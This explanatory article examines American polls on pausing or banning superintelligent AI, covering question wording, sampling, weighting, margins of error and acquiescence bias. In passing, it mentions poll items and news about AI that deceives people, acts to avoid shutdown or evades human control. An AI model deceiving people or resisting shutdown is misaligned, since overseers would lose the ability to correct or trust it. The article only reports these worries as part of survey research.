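# How public support for halting advanced AI differs between countries

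## What these polls ask and how they measure support

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have asked the public whether companies should stop building artificial intelligence beyond some level of ability, and if so for how long. Several large developers, including Meta and OpenAI, have announced plans to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, want such systems prohibited for now. Reported support for stopping varies a good deal between countries. It also varies between polls in the same country, because pollsters use "pause" and "ban" to mean different policies and find their respondents in different ways.

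Pollsters usually call the technology "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all mental tasks. They also use the terms "superhuman" and "smarter-than-human" AI.

### The two proposals behind the questions

Most of the questions echo one of two public appeals organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology.

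On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Under their proposal, the laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and other AI development would continue.

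The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has no time limit. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two conditions hold: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). (The institute's website now puts a March 2026 date on the press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).)

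The statement's signatories describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought it need not imply any particular short-term policy. Since even signatories and close readers disagree about how to describe the statement, a respondent who first encounters the idea in an online survey will probably rely heavily on the pollster's wording.

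### Four different policies

A pause stops the development of AI beyond some level for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In April 2023, three weeks after the open letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled American adults on a pause in certain kinds of AI research.

A conditional ban lifts once a stated condition is met, such as proof of safety. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the questionnaire and results of a June 2026 poll of American likely voters, includes one such option, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until further research proves such systems safe.

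In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of American adults, respondents could answer that superhuman AI should never be developed, or that it should be developed only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. The first answer supports a permanent ban, and the second supports a ban that could be lifted once that condition is met. Adding the two together combines support for two different policies.

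Regulation lets development continue under rules. For example, the AI Policy Institute offered voters the option of "regulatory guardrails" that would require companies to build in safety measures against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's poll also included an item on an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe, which in law would work much like a conditional ban. But "pause" sounds shorter and milder, and that may well affect how respondents answer.

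The capability level at which the policy starts to apply matters as much as how long it lasts. A prohibition on superintelligence would bind only when a developer came close to building it. A ban on anything more powerful than current systems would immediately stop the next model from every leading company. Its threshold also depends on when it is adopted. The same wording in 2023 would have frozen AI at roughly the level of GPT-4, which developers passed long ago. The conditions for lifting the policy vary too. The 2025 statement requires a scientific consensus and public consent, while one AI Policy Institute item requires only that the companies "demonstrate they can control" their systems. The ban option doesn't include public consent either.

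### One proposal or a choice

A single-proposal question describes one policy, and respondents say whether they support or oppose it, or whether they agree or disagree with it. In a forced-choice question, respondents choose between two or more stated policies, usually with a "not sure" option.

Single-proposal questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Writing Survey Questions*, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, notes that less educated and less informed respondents agree more readily, and that the effect grows when an interviewer is present. It recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements instead. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* reports that, of 28 academic studies that had asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement,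 27 used the single-statement format, with agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false answers.

A question about a single proposal also omits the proposal's drawbacks unless the pollster includes them. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. Support was 43% when Pew added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A question about halting AI that doesn't mention forgone medical advances or competition with China resembles the shorter Iraq question.

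The result of a forced choice depends on the alternative offered. In the June 2026 poll, 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation, but 21% chose the same ban over guardrails. Neither number is the true level of support. A single-proposal question measures how many people would accept a policy, while a forced choice measures how many prefer it to a particular alternative. The first measure is relevant to a legislator voting on a single bill, but a legislator choosing between bills needs the second.

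### Who answers

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses. Some online surveys use this method. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 American adults from a panel recruited by random selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for a reward, and is cheaper and quicker to use. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the opt-in panels that the AI Policy Institute used.

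Pollsters then weight the answers. If graduates make up 40% of the population but 50% of the sample, each graduate's answer counts for 0.8 of a person and everyone else's for 1.2. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can correct the mix of graduates and non-graduates, but it relies on the assumption that graduates who join survey panels think like those who do not. OPRE (2024), a US government research brief, warns that estimates from opt-in samples rest on strong assumptions of this sort. The assumption is a little doubtful for AI, since people who fill in online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with technology than other people.

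The best evidence on the accuracy of opt-in polls is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, of about 5,000 people each, and compared the answers with 28 official benchmarks on topics such as voting and health. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who answer yes to almost anything. About 8% of the opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2% on the other panels.

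Respondents who would say yes to any proposal inflate the measured support for halting AI. If they make up 8% of a sample and 60% of the other respondents support a pause, the poll will show about 63% support. A three-point error would not overturn a large majority, but it could account for part of a gap between two countries whose pollsters used different kinds of panel.

Chatbots filling in surveys are a newer concern, and so far the problem varies between companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool.

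Probability samples are also less trusted than they once were. All three of Pew's probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that politically engaged people are more likely to join. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, so they have a stake in the answer. Pew's comparison still favours random recruitment, though by less than textbook theory would predict.

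### The margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the true figure merely because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the largest margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which represents an evenly divided public. Sampling error is largest in that case. For 1,007 respondents, the formula gives 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points.

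The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 points for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting explains most or all of the difference, because counting some answers more than others makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to a random sample of 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)², or roughly 545 people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of almost the same size, has a margin of 4.7 points, which corresponds to about 435.

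| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula (points) | Reported margin (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 545 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | about 435 |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2,000, with no allowance for weighting |

The 2025 poll looks about twice as precise as the others, partly because its reported margin of error ignores the effect of weighting. Its pollster weighted the sample too, but calculated the margin with the simple formula. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the June 2026 poll, the margin would be about 3.0 points.

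Strictly, none of this arithmetic applies to opt-in samples, which are made up of volunteers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of error applies only to samples in which everyone had a known chance of selection. Since 2015, however, its code has let pollsters publish a measure of precision for opt-in samples if they describe the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR 2016). The pollster Gary Langer (2026) still objects, citing older AAPOR guidance that described the practice as misleading. The margin on an opt-in poll is best read as a minimum. Pew's samples of 5,000 had a simple margin of 1.4 points, but the average error in the opt-in ones was four times that.

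The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. If two countries' polls each have a margin of 4.2 points, the margin on the difference is √(4.2² + 4.2²), or about 5.9 points, so a four-point gap between them may be due to chance.

### What a fair comparison between countries needs

AAPOR (2022) advises pollsters, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." This advice is about change over time, but it applies equally to differences between countries. Pollsters should ask the same question in each country, with the same answer options, at about the same date and to the same kind of sample, using tested translations.

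Survey dates matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a new model or a widely reported accident can come between two surveys. The population sampled also matters, since likely voters in one country are not comparable with all adults in another. Online panels miss more old, poor and rural people where fewer of them use the internet. Answer options matter because the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content varies between cultures, so an agree–disagree question can produce a gap between two publics that hold the same view.

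The *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* (Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) recommends a team approach to translation, in which several people translate, review and settle the wording, test it on respondents and record their decisions. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines add that a translation must preserve a question's format as well as its meaning. A translator could easily replace "pause", for example, with a word closer to "suspend" or "halt". The task force report also warns that the problems of any single national survey grow larger in surveys across many countries, and that the organisations behind such surveys seldom tell users enough about these shortcomings, so the published margins of error can be too small.

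### Polls from sponsors with a position

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policy on which it polls the public, and it released its 2025 poll alongside the statement, so the poll's wording is worth checking. A sponsor decides what respondents learn before they answer, which alternatives they see and which number goes in the headline. Before the questions on superhuman AI, the institute's respondents read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics fear extreme risks. The institute published this text, so readers can judge whether it is balanced.

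In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. In the poll, 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", so the other 95% include people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and people who were unsure.

These answers still have some value. Organisations with a position on the subject pay for much of the polling, and discarding it all would mean losing most of the detailed questions about a ban. Other pollsters can also repeat or adapt a published question. In 2023, Rethink Priorities adapted a YouGov question on a pause and found slightly lower support, and it suggested that its more neutral framing might be one reason. The AI Policy Institute reports that it paid YouGov the same year to repeat some of the institute's questions word for word, and that the results were close to its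 own.

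## American polls on pausing or banning advanced AI

In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit research group, found that 63% of adults supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, in its survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the institute's autumn 2025 poll as probably the first large public survey of American attitudes to building such systems, although the AIMS survey came two years earlier.

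Four other pollsters conducted or published polls on the subject in September 2026. Their headlines seem to conflict. According to one, 68% of voters back a bill to ban superintelligence, while according to another, Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

### The Future of Life Institute's 64%

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online for the institute, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. The firm says it selected all of them at random, but it does not explain in its report how the panel's members joined.

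Respondents read about two kinds of AI. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. "Expert-level" AI would work on its own and match skilled professionals at tasks such as diagnosing patients or drafting contracts. Respondents chose how companies should develop each kind, if at all.

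The headline figure of 64% combines two answers that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported separately. Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
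|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 30 |
| Only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40 | 34 |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22 | 16 |
| Through normal business processes | about 12 | about 11 |
| As quickly as possible | 5 | 5 |
| Remainder, including "not sure" | about 4 | about 4 |

The figures marked "about" come from subtracting the published ones. The executive summary of Bryson Gillette's report puts the share of respondents content with the current development of expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but the detailed pages put it at 17%.

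According to the institute, only the 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Adding the roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes brings the total to only about 16%.

The institute's summary also changes the condition attached to the 34%. One passage gives the condition as "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, while the pollster's report mentions only confirmation and doesn't specify who would provide it. The summary's version is closer to the wording of the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

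Respondents to the same survey also rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. Again, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until there is proof of safety, while 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% of the sample (73 + 64 − 100) must therefore have supported both. The two are compatible if the pause comes first, but some of these respondents were probably just agreeing with anything that sounded cautious.

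The results for people who knew little about AI are also consistent with acquiescence, since these respondents appeared to favor a pause mainly when they could approve of several options at once. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot yet do. Among the lowest scorers, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group. When they had to choose a single answer about superhuman AI, only 49% picked "never" or "only after confirming", compared with 64% of the whole sample.

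For this reason, the choice between stated policies is the more informative result. Respondents still had mixed feelings about superhuman AI: 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that potential human extinction was a good reason not to. Most also doubted that a prohibition would happen, with 67% expecting companies to develop superhuman AI and 23% expecting something to prevent it.

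### The polls of September 2026

The autumn 2026 polls came after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and after a run of alarming news, including warnings about AI agents acting outside human control.

On 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A week later, Common Dreams reported the first poll on the bill (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported combining a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

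The 68% figure doesn't show how many supporters wanted the pause and how many wanted the ban. Someone who favours a pause until there are rules, but would accept superintelligence one day, has to decide whether to accept the ban to get the pause. Since only 30% of adults in the 2025 poll chose "never", many of the 68% would probably have accepted a weaker bill. Most voters must also have judged the week-old proposal from the pollster's description alone. The result is decent evidence that a majority of voters would accept such a bill, but weaker evidence that they want a permanent ban.

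CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, covers both fear of AI and views on policy. In it, 38% of respondents were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% in the poll's headline combines the first two groups. About 2% gave no answer.

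Quinnipiac also asked respondents which of four statements about the pace of development came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down, so 77% wanted development to slow or stop. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two statements or had no opinion.

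That 30% is less than half the 64% who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll a year earlier. Support was probably lower in Quinnipiac's poll because respondents could choose a slowdown instead, while the institute's respondents judged the pause by itself. A change in opinion is an unlikely explanation, because Americans had if anything become more worried between the two polls.

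Safety rules were much more popular than halting advanced AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The margin is more impressive because the question mentions this drawback.

Of the polls in this section that asked about the pace of AI, the fourth has the best sample. For AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September. The margin of error is 2.9 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too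 slow.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of 17–23 February in which 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The "too quickly" share is almost identical to that in the earlier AP-NORC poll. Among people who gave an opinion, however, it was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's, where the figures leave room for only about 1% without an opinion. Perhaps people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" when answering AP-NORC.

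### Worry, pace and prohibition

These polls measure three different attitudes: worry about what AI might do, a desire for slower progress, and support for stopping or banning some kind of AI.

| Attitude | Poll | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned 73, not concerned 25, no answer about 2 |
| View of the current pace | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |
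| View of the current pace | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly 63, about right 19, too slowly 2, not sure 16 |
| Slowing or stopping powerful AI, choice of four statements | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slow down 47, stop until safety can be evaluated 30, all other answers 23 |
| Prohibiting superhuman AI, choice of several policies | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Never 30, only after confirming safety 34, all other answers 36 |
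| Immediate pause on advanced AI, rated by itself | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support 64 |
| The Sanders-Casar bill, likely voters | Common Dreams, September 2026 | Support 68 |

The number 64 appears three times in these results, each time for a different opinion. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a ban, stricter rules, or only more patience from the companies.

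Worry about AI is a poor guide to support for halting it, even among the same respondents. In Quinnipiac's sample of Americans, 73% were concerned about human survival and 30% wanted development to stop, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose to stop development.

Some of these people may have had in mind a danger that a ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent, such as a criminal using an existing model. Such a ban is mainly a response to the risk from autonomous systems. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm.

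The results on stopping AI can be reconciled because the polls asked about different technologies. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which many people would take to include the next products from today's companies. The Future of Life Institute asked people to choose between policies for AI far more capable than any human. Someone can sensibly want companies to slow down on powerful AI and not build superhuman AI. On this reading, around three in ten Americans would stop powerful AI now, a similar share would ban superhuman AI permanently, and a majority would hold back superhuman AI at least until there is evidence that it is safe. The evidence does not show that most Americans want AI development to stop.

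### Party, age and sex

Democrats are more critical of the current pace of AI development than Republicans are. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found a 22-point gap in June and July 2026, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both surveys used probability samples, and the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

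The parties seem closer on prohibition itself. In the Future of Life Institute survey, people who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions resembled the general public in ideology, although the 16% who were content with its development leaned Republican (47%). The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll also found negligible partisan differences on regulating advanced AI.

President Donald Trump may be part of the explanation. He opposes slowing AI down because of competition with China, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. People are more likely to judge his record when asked about the current pace of AI, or about what the government has done so far, than when asked about a technology that does not exist yet. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human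 control.

Women are more opposed to superhuman AI than men. Bryson Gillette published the make-up of each camp and not the views of each sex, but a little arithmetic converts one into the other. Women made up 55% of the 64% who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions. If they are 51% of adults, then

0.55 × 64 / 0.51 ≈ 69% of women

rejected it, compared with about 59% of men. Men were about twice as likely to be content with its development, at roughly 22% to 11%. This pattern is not new: in a poll on the pause letter in April 2023, opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

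Assuming people aged 55 and over make up 38 or 39% of adults, the same calculation gives about 75% opposition in that group and 57% among younger adults. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, however, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young Americans thus appear more pessimistic about AI in general but less inclined to forbid its most advanced form. The two surveys used different samples, so the contrast is only suggestive.

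The effect of AI knowledge on people's views is less certain than the Future of Life Institute suggests. The institute reports that 72% of the people who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's 16 questions rejected superhuman AI under current conditions. But some of the questions asked whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct. People who already thought AI was dangerous would do better on these questions, so the test partly measures worry. Respondents who called themselves experts or used AI daily were more relaxed about its development.

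### Change since 2023

Support for a ban was 63% in the 2023 AIMS survey, 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll and 68% in the 2026 Data for Progress poll. These results do not establish a trend, because the pollsters described different policies and Data for Progress interviewed likely voters.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found "clear evidence" of public support for slowing AI as early as 2023. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to build it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. That December, Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Neither of these last two polls offered stopping as an option, so people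 who supported a ban would have given the same answer as people who supported modest safety checks.

Repeated questions are better evidence of change, and most of them show Americans becoming more negative about AI since 2025. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that this share had risen to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September, so the alarming news of late summer had no visible effect on it. In the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%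 in August 2026.

Fear of extinction may have grown too, but the available figures exaggerate any change. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in mid-September 2026, and Quinnipiac's figure of 73% followed two weeks later. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than the claim that AI could end the human race.

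Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The drop from 2025 was especially sharp among adults under 30.

Opinion has moved fastest on local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error.

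## Experiments that change the question or the alternatives

Support for banning data centres, or advanced AI itself, depends heavily on which alternatives a pollster offers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, for example, a temporary ban on more powerful AI led one alternative by 46 points and trailed another by 45.

### One ban against two alternatives

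Voters chose between three approaches to AI regulation, two at a time: no regulation, regulatory guardrails and the temporary ban. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

| Choice offered | Preferred option (%) | Other option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails 78 | No regulation 8 | 14 |
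| Temporary ban or no regulation | Temporary ban 63 | No regulation 17 | 19 |
| Guardrails or temporary ban | Guardrails 66 | Temporary ban 21 | 13 |

The ban has almost the same wording in both pairings. Research has to prove that "these systems" would be safe when the alternative is no regulation, and that "these more powerful models" would be safe when the alternative is guardrails. This difference is too small to explain a fall of 42 points. The order of the options doesn't explain it either. The published questionnaire lists the ban second against no regulation and first against guardrails. People tend to favour the first option, so the order probably helped the ban against guardrails, where it lost.

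All 1,007 voters seem to have answered all three questions, so the comparison is not quite an experiment, in which randomly chosen groups would get different versions of a question. The AI Policy Institute says that it split the sample for several topics, but its published results mark no split for these questions. Voters had just compared guardrails with no regulation when they reached the question that left guardrails out, so some may have picked the ban as the nearest substitute. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, though, because the margin of error on it would be about 8.4 points even if each pairing had gone to only half the sample.

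If the same people answered every question, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to guardrails.

The partisan gap also depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. When the alternative was guardrails, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose it, a gap of 8 points. The institute reported that the widest partisan gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but its published results include the 17-point gap on the ban.

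In its online summary, the AI Policy Institute also labels the ban a little inconsistently. It calls the ban "outright" where it loses to guardrails and "temporary" where it beats no regulation, though the option was temporary both times.

### The same comparison for data centres

The poll's questions on data centres are a cleaner test because both used the same wording for the ban, under which companies could not build new data centres in the respondent's community. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, and by 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, which 47% chose. The published results again don't indicate a split sample, so the order of the questions may have had some influence.

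The ban on data centres kept two-thirds of its support when guardrails became available (38 / 57), while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third (21 / 63). One likely reason is that the guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity, water or noise, so people who objected to the data centres themselves had no reason to switch.

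The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. That fits the third question, in which 73% preferred regulated data centres to unregulated ones and 6% preferred the reverse. But a large minority, 38%, would keep out even a regulated data centre.

### Is support for a ban mostly a rejection of having no rules?

The institute interprets the 63% support for a temporary ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a call for prohibition. On this view, most of these voters want some control over AI companies and chose the ban because it was the only form of control offered. The fall to 21% is strong evidence for this.

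However, a forced choice that includes an attractive compromise can understate support for a ban. The guardrails option would require companies to build in protection against AI "evading human control", which is much of what a ban is meant to achieve. The question did not mention that this protection might fail, so voters had to think of that themselves. The institute's own report lists the unsolved problem of keeping advanced AI under human control among the arguments for regulation.

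The question also required voters to choose between guardrails and a ban, although a government could put guardrails on today's models and prohibit more powerful ones. A voter worried about current AI could reasonably pick guardrails and still favour a ban on the next generation.

The institute seems right about what voters would like best, provided that guardrails work as described. About one in five still preferred the ban to such guardrails. Roughly another two in five would accept a ban if the alternative were no regulation, and their support would matter if a legislature could not agree on guardrails. A pollster could test how much of the 66% support for guardrails depends on confidence that they would work by telling a random half of respondents that experts disagree about whether they would.

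None of these questions offered a permanent ban, so the institute's poll can't show how many voters would drop their support without the words "for the time being". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll suggests that the condition matters, since about half of those who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions would allow it once it was proven safe.

### Statements with no alternative

In the same poll, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. This statement covers only AI smarter than humans, while the ban that 21% supported covered anything more powerful than current systems. It also describes what companies should do without making anything illegal, and respondents saw no alternative or argument against it. Many voters probably agreed with the statement and then chose guardrails as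 the way to put it into practice.

The AI Policy Institute tested two other bare statements, which received 84% and 86% support. Eight further questions gave supporters' and critics' arguments before asking for an opinion, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The policies also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey provides more direct evidence of acquiescence. Respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and, separately, the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% agreed with the first version and 37% with the second. The total is 108%, so roughly 8% or more must have agreed with both.

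If people's tendency to agree inflates each answer by a similar amount, the best estimate of support is about 67%, midway between 71% and 63% (100 − 37). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) applies a similar correction to support for slowing AI by averaging responses to three statements, one of them reversed so that disagreement counts as support. Its measure of support for bans lacks this correction because all three statements begin "I support", so a person who agreed with everything would appear to firmly support banning advanced AI.

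The 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI in the AIMS survey also excludes people without an opinion. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports all its agreement figures this way. If a tenth of the sample had no opinion, for example, 63% of the rest would be about 57% of the whole sample. Most of the polls described so far report shares of the whole sample, so their figures are not directly comparable with this one.

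### The 2023 pause question and its endorsers

The open letter of March 2023 led to several versions of one question, all about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

| Pollster and date | What respondents read first | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing profound risks | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57 | 22 |
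| YouGov, 7–11 April | The text used on 3 April | 61 | 19 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | That text and the critics' reply | 60 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities, later in April | Some technology leaders had signed, and others disagreed | 51 | 25 |

YouGov (2023) put the original question to 20,810 adults, and 41% supported a pause strongly. After complaints that the question mentioned only people in favour, YouGov ran a proper experiment, giving 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions at random. It found that the wording seemed to have little effect. (Rethink Priorities gives the lowest result as 58%, not 57%.)

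The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around 7.6 points. The estimated effect of the letter's signatories was a four-point increase in support, but the true effect could be zero or ten points.

Support for the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, a bigger change than any between the three versions. The margin of error on this difference is about 5.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. YouGov points out that the earlier poll came soon after the letter appeared. The surrounding questions had also changed, and respondents in the later poll had already considered AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction.

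Respondents to the AIMS survey answered both the original question and a version that gave only the critics' view, that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report 69% support with the original wording and 66% with the critics' view alone. Some respondents may have repeated their earlier answer for consistency, so the true effect could be larger.

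Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults and weakened the endorsement by replacing "more than 1,000" with "some" and mentioning leaders who disagreed. Support was nine points lower than in YouGov's most balanced version. But Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% in YouGov's version. The neutral option therefore doesn't explain the gap unless most people who chose it would otherwise have supported a pause. The organisations also used different panels and statistical adjustments, so it is hard to say how much the description of the signatories mattered.

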